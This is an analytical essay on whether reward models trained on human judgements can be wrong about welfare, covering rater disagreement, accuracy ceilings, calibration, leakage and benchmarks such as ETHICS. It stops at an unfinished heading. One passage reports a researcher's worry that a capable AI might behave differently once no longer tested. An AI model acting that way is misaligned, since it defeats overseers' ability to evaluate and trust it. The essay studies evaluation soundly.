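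A reward model cannot identify which part of a choice came from a false belief using the choice alone, because many combinations of beliefs and values could lead to the same choice. Developers would need more information from raters. They could ask whether the raters had noticed the swelling, and the answer would not be a welfare judgement.

Developers can also train a reward model on one set of judgements and test it on a better one. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium start from considered judgements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as judgements made in circumstances appropriate for moral deliberation. Developers could test a model trained on hurried raters' judgements against those of a panel that has read each description carefully and consulted a doctor. The panel's judgements are still human, but the model did not learn from them, so they could show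 that it is wrong.

So the sceptical argument holds only for errors that no human judgement, however well informed, would ever reveal. Whether such errors are possible depends on what welfare is, and on whether there are facts about it to get wrong.

### Learning values or defining them

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina.

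Either the teapot is there or it isn't, even though nobody has searched space well enough to be certain and perhaps nobody ever will. Armstrong argues that the football match is different because we already know everything relevant. Diego Maradona scored Argentina's first goal with his hand, which the rules forbid, but the referee allowed it, and Argentina went through to the semi-final. Whether Argentina "really" won depends on whether winning means getting the official result or getting it within the rules, and no further fact could settle that.

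Researchers often assume that people have a true reward function, which Armstrong calls $R$, and offer a procedure $P$ for estimating it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have only defined human values as whatever $P$ produces. When $P$ gives strange results, someone who believes in $R$ will try to make $P$ converge on it better, although nobody has a satisfactory definition of $R$. Armstrong thinks it is better to ask whether $P$ is a good definition of human values, even if a true $R$ exists.

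For a reward model, $P$ is the whole process of choosing raters, collecting comparisons, combining them and fitting scores. If welfare is defined as whatever score this process produces, the model can't be wrong, so there is no error to test for. Under a less extreme definition, where "better for her" means "preferred by a majority of the population", the model can be wrong about what the majority prefers, just as someone can be wrong about the official result of a football match.

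Armstrong's advice is useful, but we still need some idea of welfare before we choose a definition. A procedure that declares the pie better for the woman is a bad definition of welfare. The obvious reason is that the pie would make her seriously ill, and this is a reason only if being ill is bad for her. We would need such an idea even if, as Armstrong might answer, definitions should suit our purposes, as the official result of a tournament suits its organisers. The purpose of a welfare model is presumably to help people, and we can't judge whether a definition serves that purpose without some idea of what is good for them.

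### Are people accurate about human values by definition?

A related dispute took place in the comments on *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post in which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued for combining human and AI raters. The post described human values as a "slice" of data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. (The experiments in the accompanying paper, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), concerned fact-checking, so they can't settle the matter.)

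A reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that this assumption is convenient for easy questions but breaks down on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them, and might even prefer the result of a non-human process. This would be a paradox if people were always accurate about their values.

Sophie Bridgers, replying on behalf of her co-authors, separated an empirical claim from a definitional one. The empirical claim was that people can be inaccurate about their own values, and about what those values imply, when they have too little time or expertise or the wrong incentives. The definitional claim was that an AI's action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even in the best conditions. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word for the definitional claim, and that it would have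 been better to say that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. To get better information, she suggested deliberation, more diverse experts and help from AI. For example, people could discuss a series of questions, an AI could draft a constitution from their answers, and the people could then criticise the draft.

Steiner still disagreed. He doubted that people are consistent even in neutral settings, and asked how there could be a single notion of accuracy when their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments. He also pointed out that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, and that an AI that could accurately predict the committee's verdict would not need it to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate without asking people. She added that values change, and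 that a capable AI might behave differently once it was no longer being tested.

Both sides accept that a rater's label can differ from what they would say in better conditions, so both accept that a reward model can be wrong by the standard of informed judgement. Bridgers seems right that someone eventually has to check the predictions. Steiner's worry about reading lists is harder to answer. If two equally careful and well-informed panels would reach opposite conclusions because they read the same arguments in a different order, informed judgement does not provide a single standard.

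The definitional claim also doesn't apply well to welfare. If nobody would endorse an action on reflection, we can reasonably say that it doesn't express human values, but we need a further argument to show that it would be bad for the person it affects. For example, if everyone despised rest, they might still be better off getting some.

### Values without a ground truth

Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, argues that there is no single, unchanging set of human values for an AI to learn, because the right value to act on varies with small changes in context. For example, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but perhaps not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. He still thinks there is desirable behaviour in each situation, so values can be correct locally but not globally, and he compares three ways of finding these local values.

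The first comes from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, and neither can know how the other's enjoyment compares with their own. Each estimates the ratio of what is at stake for Alice to what is at stake for Bob. Suppose Alice puts it at 3 and Bob at 0.5. They take turns moving their estimates closer together until they agree. If they agree on 2, both accept that Alice has more at stake, and she gets the cookie. If they agree on 0.8, Bob gets it. The ratio they agree on depends on who gives way, so the result is a convention that could have been different.

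When a person's values change over time, Richard Pettigrew's method takes a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves value each option. In Saarinen's example, someone decides how much income to save for retirement. Saving 15% is worth 10 to the future self, 6 to the present self and 3 to the past self, while saving 10% is worth 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10% scores higher, at about 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, saving 15% scores higher, at 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew offers considerations for setting the weights, such as how much a past self sacrificed, but no fixed rule.

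Abram Demski's proposal, which Saarinen prefers, starts with several pools of AI systems that people expect to behave well on a task. Systems from one pool propose candidates, systems from another judge them, and the best-ranked candidates form a new pool. The process repeats until further rounds change nothing, though people can always add another round if their values change. Saarinen likes that this allows improvement without treating the current values as final.

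His starting point is weaker than it appears, because a fact can depend on context and still be a fact. Cherry pie, for example, is good for most people who want it and bad for the woman with the allergy. Even if values are only locally correct, a reward model can be wrong by scoring a particular case incorrectly. Saarinen also criticises the first method because two people might converge on robbing a bank together. That would not be a fault if the convention were the only standard, so he needs a standard outside the procedure to say that it has gone wrong, much as Armstrong needs one to call a definition bad.

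### Who can be wrong about welfare

Hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories disagree about how far a mistake about welfare could spread.

If welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, everybody can be wrong about it at once, because how pleasant a life is doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life, without your knowing they weren't real. Many people who understand the offer think accepting it would be bad for them. If the machine would give them more pleasure overall, a hedonist has to say they are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the strongest defence of hedonism is to question how much such natural beliefs are worth as evidence. A hedonist therefore can't treat informed judgement as the final test of a reward model. John Stuart Mill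 gave informed judgement a larger role, because he thought people who had experienced two kinds of pleasure were the competent judges of which was more valuable.

On the simplest desire theory, what is good for you is getting what you want, so you can't want the wrong things for their own sake. You can still be wrong about whether a desire has been satisfied. Someone in Nozick's machine may believe that they have written a great novel, as they wanted to, when they haven't. You may also misjudge how much satisfying one desire will frustrate others. Heathwood says that eating the cherry pie is good in itself for the person who wants it, but bad overall, because it frustrates later desires, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike.

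Many desire theorists instead define what is good for a person as what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan raised to be a monk, who turns down work as a cook or gardener outside the monastery because he has no conception of what either life would be like. On this view, he and everyone he knows may be wrong about which life is best for him, but his fully informed desires can't be, because they determine what is good for him.

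This differs from the standard of informed judgement because it concerns what the monk would want for himself rather than what informed raters would think of his life. It is also hard to state. The philosopher James Griffin observed that he might love caviar if he were better informed, but that giving it to him as he was would do him no favour. Some theorists therefore ask what the informed self would want the actual self to have. But the informed self might despise the actual one and wish him ill. Heathwood notes that stipulating that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual self appears circular, since it uses the idea of what is good for someone to explain what is good for them. Developers would risk a similar circle if they tested a reward model against an expert panel chosen for its good judgement about welfare.

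Objective list theories allow the deepest mistakes about welfare. If knowledge and friendship are good for people who neither want nor enjoy them, a whole society could fail to see this, and more information about the world might not help. We can only decide what belongs on the list by reflective judgement, which can be mistaken. The encyclopedia adds that hedonism and desire theories share this problem, because accepting either also takes reflective judgement. Some philosophers limit the scope for error by counting an item as good for someone only if that person also enjoys or wants it.

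Whether a score is correct can depend on which of these theories is true, even when every rater agrees. John Rawls imagined a talented person whose chief aim is to count blades of grass. In the encyclopedia's version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options. Suppose 100 careful, well-informed raters all judge this life to be worse for her than one spent on mathematics, and a reward model learns to score it lower. The model may well be right on an objective list theory that includes achievement, but it and all 100 raters are wrong on an informed desire theory.

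## How disagreement between people limits accuracy

If 80 of 100 raters give the same verdict on the cherry pie, a reward model that gives everyone one verdict can agree with at most those 80. Disagreement between raters therefore sets an accuracy ceiling, which is the highest agreement such a model can reach. Developers need to know this ceiling to interpret a held-out test, since 60% accuracy is poor if the ceiling is 95% but close to the best possible if it is 61%.

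### Ceilings and agreement between raters

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers A to B. A model that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability $p$, and a model that always picks B does so with probability $1-p$. The best fixed verdict is the majority's, and the ceiling is

$$\max(p,\,1-p)$$

Two randomly chosen raters agree if both prefer A, which has probability $p^2$, or if both prefer B, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. They therefore agree with probability

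$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

| Share preferring A | Ceiling for a model | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 60% of raters prefer A to B, a model can predict individual raters' choices with at most 60% accuracy, which it reaches by always choosing A. Two randomly chosen raters would agree only 52% of the time. The model agrees with people more often because it always sides with the majority, while 40% of raters don't, so this higher agreement isn't a sign of superhuman judgement.

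The highest accuracy a model can reach is above the rate at which raters agree with each other, unless the raters are unanimous or evenly divided. People often mistake the agreement rate for this limit. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which studied the feelings that tweets express, proposed agreement between raters as an approximate upper bound on a model's performance.

The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of the ceilings for its comparisons, and datasets with the same average agreement rate can have different ceilings. If every comparison splits raters 80 to 20, two raters agree 68% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If raters are unanimous on 36% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, two raters also agree 68% of the time, but the ceiling is 68%.

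### Ceilings from small panels

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, calculated two ceilings on accuracy for a dataset of preferences about graphic design. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared images from four AI image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The five designers in a group split 5–0 on 17.3% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

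The first ceiling is the average size of the majority:

$$0.173\times 1+0.361\times 0.8+0.466\times 0.6\approx 0.741$$

The second supposes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 pairs:

$$0.173+0.361+0.466\times 0.5=0.767$$

Zhu and colleagues regard any accuracy above 0.78 as suspect. A model can learn what most designers like, but it can't learn from other examples which way a nearly even vote went. If it predicts those votes correctly too, the most likely explanation is that the test votes leaked into the training data. Their best model reached 0.611, well below either ceiling.

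Both ceilings are approximate, though. The model got 60.2% of the 3–2 pairs right, so the votes on these pairs were perhaps not entirely random. Some 3–2 votes presumably reflect a real majority among designers in general, which a good model could predict without leakage.

The first ceiling is also too high as an estimate for designers in general. If five raters voted by tossing coins, they would sometimes split 5–0 or 4–1 by luck, so the majority would average 68.75% of the votes. Yet no model could predict a new vote better than chance. (Zhu and colleagues print 62.5%, but the distribution in their appendix gives 68.75%.) Agreement between pairs of raters doesn't have this bias. The designers' actual splits imply that two designers agreed 57.6% of the time, which would put the ceiling for predicting a new designer's choice between 58% and 69%.

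Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, found the same kind of uncertainty in a dataset of short texts, each labelled for emotion by an average of about 3.4 people. With seven categories of emotion, the lowest achievable error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. A representative model's actual error was 39%, so it could have been improved by as much as 13 percentage points or not at all. Inoshita thought it safe to claim only that at least a third of the model's error was impossible for any model to remove.

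The ceiling also depends on what the model is tested against. If 60% of a population prefers A, a model that picks A will agree with a random rater 60% of the time, with the majority of a five-person panel 68% of the time, and with the majority of a very large panel almost always. Inoshita therefore calculates separate ceilings for tests against single raters, majority labels and vote shares. He also divides the raters into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to test the model, so that the same chance variation in votes doesn't affect both.

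Inoshita treats a model that still beats the ceiling as a warning sign. Leakage is one possible cause, but the ceiling may also be too low or belong to a different kind of test. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes an innocent case, in which models classified recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. The usual levels of agreement between experts did not limit accuracy on one dataset, because a single team had labelled it and a model could learn that team's habits. Similarly, a model of welfare judgements might predict a small team's verdicts very well but do much worse on anyone else's.

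### Correcting for random error

Some researchers also try to estimate how accurate a model would be if its raters made no mistakes. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this for a function that scores travel itineraries. They asked 203 travel specialists to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three specialists judging each pair. The specialists could choose either itinerary or neither. Two specialists judging the same pair gave the same answer 71.69% of the time.

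The correction assumes that each pair has one true answer, that a specialist finds it with probability $r$, and that a specialist who misses it is equally likely to give either of the other two answers. Two specialists then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

$$0.7169=r^2+\frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

This gives $r\approx 0.839$, so specialists are right about 84% of the time. The scoring function agreed with the specialists' verdicts 60.29% of the time. If $m$ is how often it finds the true answer, then

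$$0.6029=m\,r+\frac{(1-m)(1-r)}{2}$$

and $m\approx 0.689$. The function's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, without any change to the function.

Part of this increase arises because the second equation applies to agreement with a single specialist, but the 60.29% is agreement with the majority of three. Majority verdicts should contain fewer random errors, so the correction to the function's score should be smaller.

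The larger problem is the assumption that disagreement is random error around one truth. Qu and colleagues check their calculation by predicting how often all three specialists should agree, and their prediction of about 59% matches the observed rate. This match is weak support for the assumption because, given how often pairs of specialists agree, any explanation in which three specialists rarely give three different answers predicts a figure just above 57.5%. This is true whether the specialists disagree because of carelessness or because they value different things in a holiday.

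The correction goes badly wrong in the cherry pie example. Two raters agree 68% of the time, which, with two possible answers, gives an estimate that each rater is 80% reliable. A model that always picks the pie agrees with 80% of raters, and the correction converts this into a perfect score by treating as noise the answers of the 20 raters who noticed that the woman's lips had swelled.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether disagreement among designers was noise by looking for cycles in their majority preferences, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raters who ranked four images at random would produce a cycle about 21% of the time. Zhu and colleagues expected factions with conflicting tastes to produce more cycles than this, and random variation around a shared ranking to produce fewer. The actual rates were between 6% and 15%, and they concluded that there were no factions.

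People can differ in their values without producing cycles in the majority's preferences. If there are two factions of unequal size, and everyone within a faction has the same ranking, the larger faction wins every comparison, so there are no cycles. The 51 raters who put comfort first and the 49 who reject misleading the man differ in their values, yet their majority ranking is A, B, C.

### Asking the same rater twice

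Asking the same rater twice reveals more about why answers differ than asking each rater once. Suppose that 60% of answers favour A over B. At one extreme, every rater is unsure and picks A 60% of the time. At the other, 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. Two different raters agree 52% of the time in both cases, so data with one answer per rater can't distinguish them. But if developers ask the same rater twice, she agrees with her earlier answer 52% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second.

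Most groups will be somewhere in between. If $q$ is the probability that a particular rater picks A on any given occasion, and her two answers are independent, then

$$\text{self-agreement}-\text{agreement between raters}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(q)$, the variance, measures how much raters differ in their tendency to pick A. If the gap is zero, all the disagreement comes from inconsistency. A large gap means that raters have stable differences.

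In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, raters agreed with themselves more than with one another in all but one dataset, which contained many poor-quality Spanish labels. The raters were judging what tweets expressed, so this is only indirect evidence about welfare judgements, but people probably have at least as many stable differences about what makes a life go well.

The gap also shows how much more accurate a model could be if it were given the rater's identity. If everyone is consistent, a model given each rater's views could in principle reach 100%, but the ceiling stays at 60% if everyone is unsure, even when the model is given the rater's name.

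When people rate the same case twice, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Two raters may also disagree consistently for reasons other than their values. For example, someone who skims the description of the woman with the allergy may overlook the swelling both times.

### Predicting how the votes divide

A reward model can predict the share of people on each side of a comparison as well as the winner. Its calibration is how closely the predicted shares match the actual ones. This is straightforward for a single comparison, and the model of the pie and the tart predicted the 80–20 split exactly.

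A single set of scores cannot always match several comparisons at once. For the man's three messages, the best single set predicted that 33% of raters would prefer A to B, but 51% did. Two sets of scores can match the raters on every comparison if their votes are weighted. The first set ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 51%, and the second ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 49%.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, develop this idea. They call a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that prefer the first answer equals the share of people who do. When the match is imperfect, they measure the error as the average of

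$$(\hat p-p)^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the functions' share and $p$ is the people's. A single function casts one vote, so its $\hat p$ is either 0 or 1. Its error on a comparison can't be lower than

$$\min\{p^2,\,(1-p)^2\}$$

This floor is $0.2^2=0.04$ for the pie, 0.16 for a 60–40 split, and about 0.24 for messages A and B. Five equally weighted functions, four of which score the pie higher, would have no error on the pie.

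Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of functions can come close to matching any population's preferences, and that the number of functions needed depends on the acceptable error, not the population's size. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they built an approximate one. They trained one reward model on the vote shares, trained the next on the remaining errors, readjusted the weights, and repeated this until they had eight models. They tested the method on four preference datasets, one of which used scores from other models in place of human votes. On prompts held out from training, two to four models together often had a lower error than the lowest any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

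The floor applies only if a single function's prediction is counted as a whole vote for one side. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts 80% for the pie has no error on that comparison if 80% of people choose it, so the experiment doesn't show that several models predict vote shares better than one good set of probabilities. Halpern and colleagues count whole votes because an assistant trained on a reward function will mostly follow its ranking, however narrow the margin. Their result matters mainly to developers who want several assistants that reflect different views.

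A panel of four raters drawn from a population that splits 80–20 will often divide 4–0 or 2–2, so even a perfectly calibrated set of functions would show an average squared error of $0.8\times 0.2/4=0.04$ against the panel's vote shares. The functions also needn't correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares.

Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove functions whose judgements differ unusually often from the population's, with only a limited loss of calibration. This could keep extreme views out of an assistant, but in a dataset with many cases like the cherry pie, it could also remove the only function that gives serious weight to allergies.

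Ratings on a scale need a different method. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts one best known from image generators. The model starts with a random number and refines it in steps into a plausible score for an answer. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may cluster around one value or several.

They compared these scores with repeated human ratings of the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4. People often disagreed widely, with helpfulness ratings at least two points apart for 43% of answers. For helpfulness, the model was closer to the human ratings on all three measures of distance than a baseline that predicts the same overall spread for every answer. One measure is roughly how far ratings would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match, and this distance was 0.80 points for the model and 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness,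 the model was closer than the baseline on that measure but further away on the other two.

The model's scores also formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed. They did so for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63% of answers that had received both low and high ratings. The model has learned something about which answers divide people, but its scores formed separate clusters for too many fairly uncontroversial answers for it to detect disagreement reliably.

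Ordinary reward models give a single score, and some evidence suggests that this score is less informative when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgements of answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people judged each item, compared with the typical three or so. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. All three kinds of score agreed less closely with people's ratings for answers that people disagreed about, and for answers of similar quality.

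Some of this drop is probably a statistical effect. When answers have nearly the same average rating, there is little variation to predict, so the correlation would fall even for a good model. This also affects highly disputed answers, because their average ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale. The most disputed groups were also small, and the smallest had only 15 of the 750 answers (2%). Still, a developer who looks only at a model's overall correlation will overestimate how well it handles disputed cases.

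### Opinion about welfare, or welfare itself

All of these studies used preferences, ratings of quality or labels of emotion. A perfectly calibrated model trained on welfare judgements instead would predict that 80% of raters think the pie is better for the woman, but it might not have learned anything about her welfare.

A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of such days. The reward model's 80% is a prediction about votes, so it doesn't mean that the pie has an 80% chance of being better for her.

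Even if raters are good judges, the share who vote for an option isn't the probability that it is better. Suppose that 100 raters compare a pie and a tart, which start out equally likely to be better. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each vote for the pie then multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and each vote for the tart divides them by four. After 80 votes to 20, the odds are $4^{60}$ to 1, so the pie is almost certainly better. But if the 80 all overlooked the same thing, their votes give little more evidence than one vote, and the pie may well be worse despite the same 80 to 20 split.

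A calibrated model can track welfare more closely if it learns from better-informed votes. If 80% of raters choose the pie but only 3% do once someone has pointed out the swelling, a model that predicts both figures has learned that the allergy changes people's minds, which is a good reason to trust the second figure more. The model is still predicting opinion, but the second figure reflects opinion that takes account of something that matters to the woman.

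Developers can also use predicted disagreement to decide where to look for mistakes. On one benchmark of helpfulness comparisons, Wang and colleagues found that their model was right 81% of the time overall, and 88% of the time after they excluded the 30% of comparisons with the least decisive scores. Developers could send such indecisive comparisons to a more careful panel. This method can only flag a mistake if some raters disagree. If all 100 raters had missed the swelling, a calibrated model would predict a unanimous vote for the pie, and developers would have no reason to check it.

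## What held-out tests have shown

The difficulty of a held-out test depends largely on what the developers held out, which may be pairs, items, raters or a whole population. Two reward models can therefore both predict 85% of held-out welfare judgements even though one test was much easier.

### What a test can hold out

Suppose a model learns from judgements about desserts for the woman with the cherry allergy, in which raters put the pie above the tart and the tart above a plain biscuit. A test on new pairs might compare the pie with the biscuit. Both were in the training data, so the model could pass by storing a number for each dessert, without learning anything about why people prefer one to another. If it fails, it hasn't learned a consistent ranking even of the desserts it was trained on.

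A test on new items uses desserts or people not in the training data, such as a man with a nut allergy who badly wants a slice of almond cake. The model can't judge his case from stored numbers, so it has to use the description. Such a test can show that a model has relied on features that happened to accompany the right answers in training, such as longer descriptions.

Testing a model on the judgements of new raters, who supplied none of its training data, can show that it has learned the habits of a few individuals. The models of brain recordings learned such habits from one team's labels.

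A new population differs from the training raters as a group, for example in country or profession. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret here. A model trained on Americans' judgements may predict Japanese raters' judgements less accurately and still be right about what is good for people, since either group could be mistaken. Doctors are also a new population, and a test on their judgements would probably count against a model that recommends the pie.

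Changing several of these things at once makes the test more demanding, but a poor score then doesn't show which change caused it.

### Leakage

All of these tests assume that no information about the test judgements reached the model during training. When some does, researchers call it leakage, and it usually inflates the score. If a model has memorised a share $f$ of the test pairs and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its measured accuracy is

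$$f+(1-f)\,a$$

A model that gets 70% of unfamiliar pairs right will score 76% if it has memorised a fifth of the test.

The simplest cause is overlap between the training and test data. The developers of Skywork-Reward, a widely used reward model, removed 4,957 of roughly 80,000 training pairs because they overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*).

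Near-copies can cause the same problem, and removing exact duplicates leaves them in. Researchers also leak information from the test set when they train a model several times and report the run that did best on it. Language models learn from web text that may include public test sets, so a model can have seen the answers before anyone trains it to score.

### The utilitarianism task in ETHICS

The pleasantness rankings that Hendrycks and colleagues collected in 2020 form the utilitarianism task of ETHICS, a larger dataset about morality. In one pair, someone eats something that looks tasty but turns out to be sour, either an apple or a capsule of laundry detergent. Another pair compares learning on your birthday that you have cancer with learning it at your wedding. Some scenarios share a first sentence, which makes them harder to rank by topic alone.

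Seven workers checked each pair of neighbours in a set's ranking, and the researchers kept the set only if a majority agreed with the original order for every pair. This filter is fairly weak and mainly removes rankings that most people reject. Four votes out of seven are enough, so a single pair would pass half the time if all seven workers chose at random.

The researchers trained their models with the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model and tested them on new scenarios from the same kind of worker. They made two test sets, one harder than the other. To choose examples for the harder set, they trained two small language models on four-fifths of the examples, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with different splits. They then selected the examples the small models did worst on, to remove pairs that a model can rank from superficial cues, such as an unpleasant word.

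| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3 | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

Word averaging ignores the order of words, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit me" from "I bit the dog". It still got more than two-thirds of the normal test right. A large part of the other models' scores may therefore reflect which words are pleasant rather than what happens to the person.

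Its 42.6% on the hard test is below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had selected pairs on which such cues mislead. The hard test therefore doesn't show how accurate a model is on ordinary pairs. It may also have been hardest for models related to the two small ones, which were cut-down versions of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT-large lost 25 points on the hard test, whereas GPT-3, which was given only a few examples in its prompt, lost 9.

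Hendrycks and colleagues reported each model's best run as measured on the test sets, which biases the published scores slightly upward. Because the normal test has about 4,800 pairs, this selection probably added less than a percentage point.

### How pleasant a video is to watch

Two years later, in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to short, silent videos from Reddit and Instagram. Their Video to Valence dataset ranks videos by pleasantness, which they treat as a measure of well-being. The training set has 11,038 comparisons. The test set has 4,947 comparisons and ranked lists, all using videos that are not in the training set.

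The best model correctly predicted 86.7% of the test comparisons. It had first been trained to recognise human actions in other videos, and without that training the same design predicted 63.4%. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the model on whole lists of three or four videos. It put 44.6% of the lists in the right order, compared with 17% for guessing.

The second result is worse than a 13.3% error rate would explain. A list of four contains three comparisons between neighbours, and a list of three contains two. If the model had been wrong on 13.3% of those comparisons, at most $3\times 13.3\%\approx 40\%$ of lists could have contained a mistake, so it would have got at least 60% of lists right. Its actual score implies that it was wrong on at least 18% of the comparisons. Perhaps the videos in a list tended to be closer together in pleasantness. A higher error rate on similar items would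 matter in practice because developers often use a reward model to choose among several similar answers.

**What did the filter do to these figures?** Nine workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if eight or nine agreed. If the nine are a random sample of raters who judge independently, the chance that a pair survives depends on how raters in general divide:

| Division among raters | Chance of surviving |
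|---|---|
| 50–50 | 4% |
| 60–40 | 7% |
| 80–20 | 44% |
| 95–5 | 93% |

The filter removes most disputed pairs, which raises the highest achievable accuracy to nearly 100%. The model's remaining errors are therefore mostly mistakes about what people find pleasant, not a result of disagreement among raters. But the 86.7% accuracy doesn't apply to pairs in general. If half of all pairs were this clear-cut and the model could only guess on the rest, it would agree with raters on about 68% of all pairs.

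Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. Raters split 80 to 20 on the cherry pie and the lemon tart, and that pair would pass this filter 44% of the time, almost always with the pie as the winner. They split 51 to 49 on the comforting and the gentle messages, which would pass about 4% of the time. When they did, the label would match the minority's preference in more than two cases out of five.

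The instructions probably raised agreement further. Mazeika and colleagues asked workers which video they thought *other workers* would find more pleasant, and excluded workers whose answers seemed random. Even a worker who loved horror films would have had reason to rank them low. The labels are therefore closer to predictions of common opinion than to reports of the workers' own experience.

There is some evidence that these forecasts were good. For a companion dataset, about 13 people per video had reported which of 27 emotions they felt while watching. A simple formula based on all 27 emotions predicted 89.6% of the pleasantness comparisons, while joy alone predicted 51%. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had favoured pairs of videos whose reported emotions differed widely, but it does connect the rankings to what viewers said they felt. Still, how pleasant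 it is to watch 14 seconds of video is only a small part of anyone's welfare, and on many theories it isn't an especially important one.

### Newer models and a Japanese dataset

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested how much information about pleasantness language models contain before they are trained on the ETHICS task. They took the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each scenario, and found the direction along which these varied most. They used the training labels only to learn which end of that direction was more pleasant and where to set the cutoff. With one OpenAI model, this method got 73.9% of the test pairs right, nearly as many as BERT-large after full training.

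That was an unusually good case. With a single direction, the four families of models they tried averaged between 53% and 63%. Using 300 directions raised the best score to 81.8%. Freire and colleagues also cite a score of 88% on ETHICS for GPT-4 with careful prompting, but the dataset had been public for about three years by then, so some of it may have leaked into the training data. Newer models don't necessarily do better. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports about 70% on the utilitarianism task for a language model given no examples.

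Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models trained on general preferences can also predict welfare judgements. They had five open reward models released in 2024 score each scenario as a reply to the question "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" Accuracy on the normal test ranged from 42% to 59%, which suggests that the models had learned almost nothing relevant.

But a description of a pleasant afternoon is not a sensible reply to that question. When the researchers instead asked for a description of a situation that someone would find pleasant, the same models scored between 69% and 79%. The largest rose from 42% to 69% without any change to its parameters, so the low scores were mostly due to a fault in the test. The higher scores are direct evidence that preference models can predict judgements of pleasantness fairly well, although much of that ability may come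 from the underlying language models. The best of the five still scored below ALBERT-xxlarge, an older model trained on pleasantness comparisons.

*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, built with new scenarios and Japanese-speaking workers. In one pair of scenarios, dry air might dry your futon faster or make you thirsty. Three or four workers checked each label. Their agreement was only 0.18 for well-being, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.59 for every other category. Takeshita and Rzepka suggest that workers relied on their own ideas of well-being, which differ a lot.

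The researchers then discarded the examples on which workers were split. On a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining well-being pairs, GPT-4o got 93.4% right after seeing eight examples, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 59.7%. GPT-4o's score is impressive, but it would almost certainly have been lower if the split pairs had been kept. It shows that GPT-4o can usually identify the better outcome when Japanese workers agree on one, though they often disagree about well-being.

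GPT-4o did not learn the task from one population's labels, such as Americans', so this still doesn't test whether a model trained on one population's welfare judgements predicts another's. Hendrycks and colleagues compared populations directly, but on moral verdicts. They asked workers in India to relabel scenarios from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, and the workers' majority label matched the existing one 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches.

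A different kind of test compares models' predictions with people's ratings of their own lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four language models predicted life satisfaction across 64 countries less accurately than simple regressions did.

### CoVal

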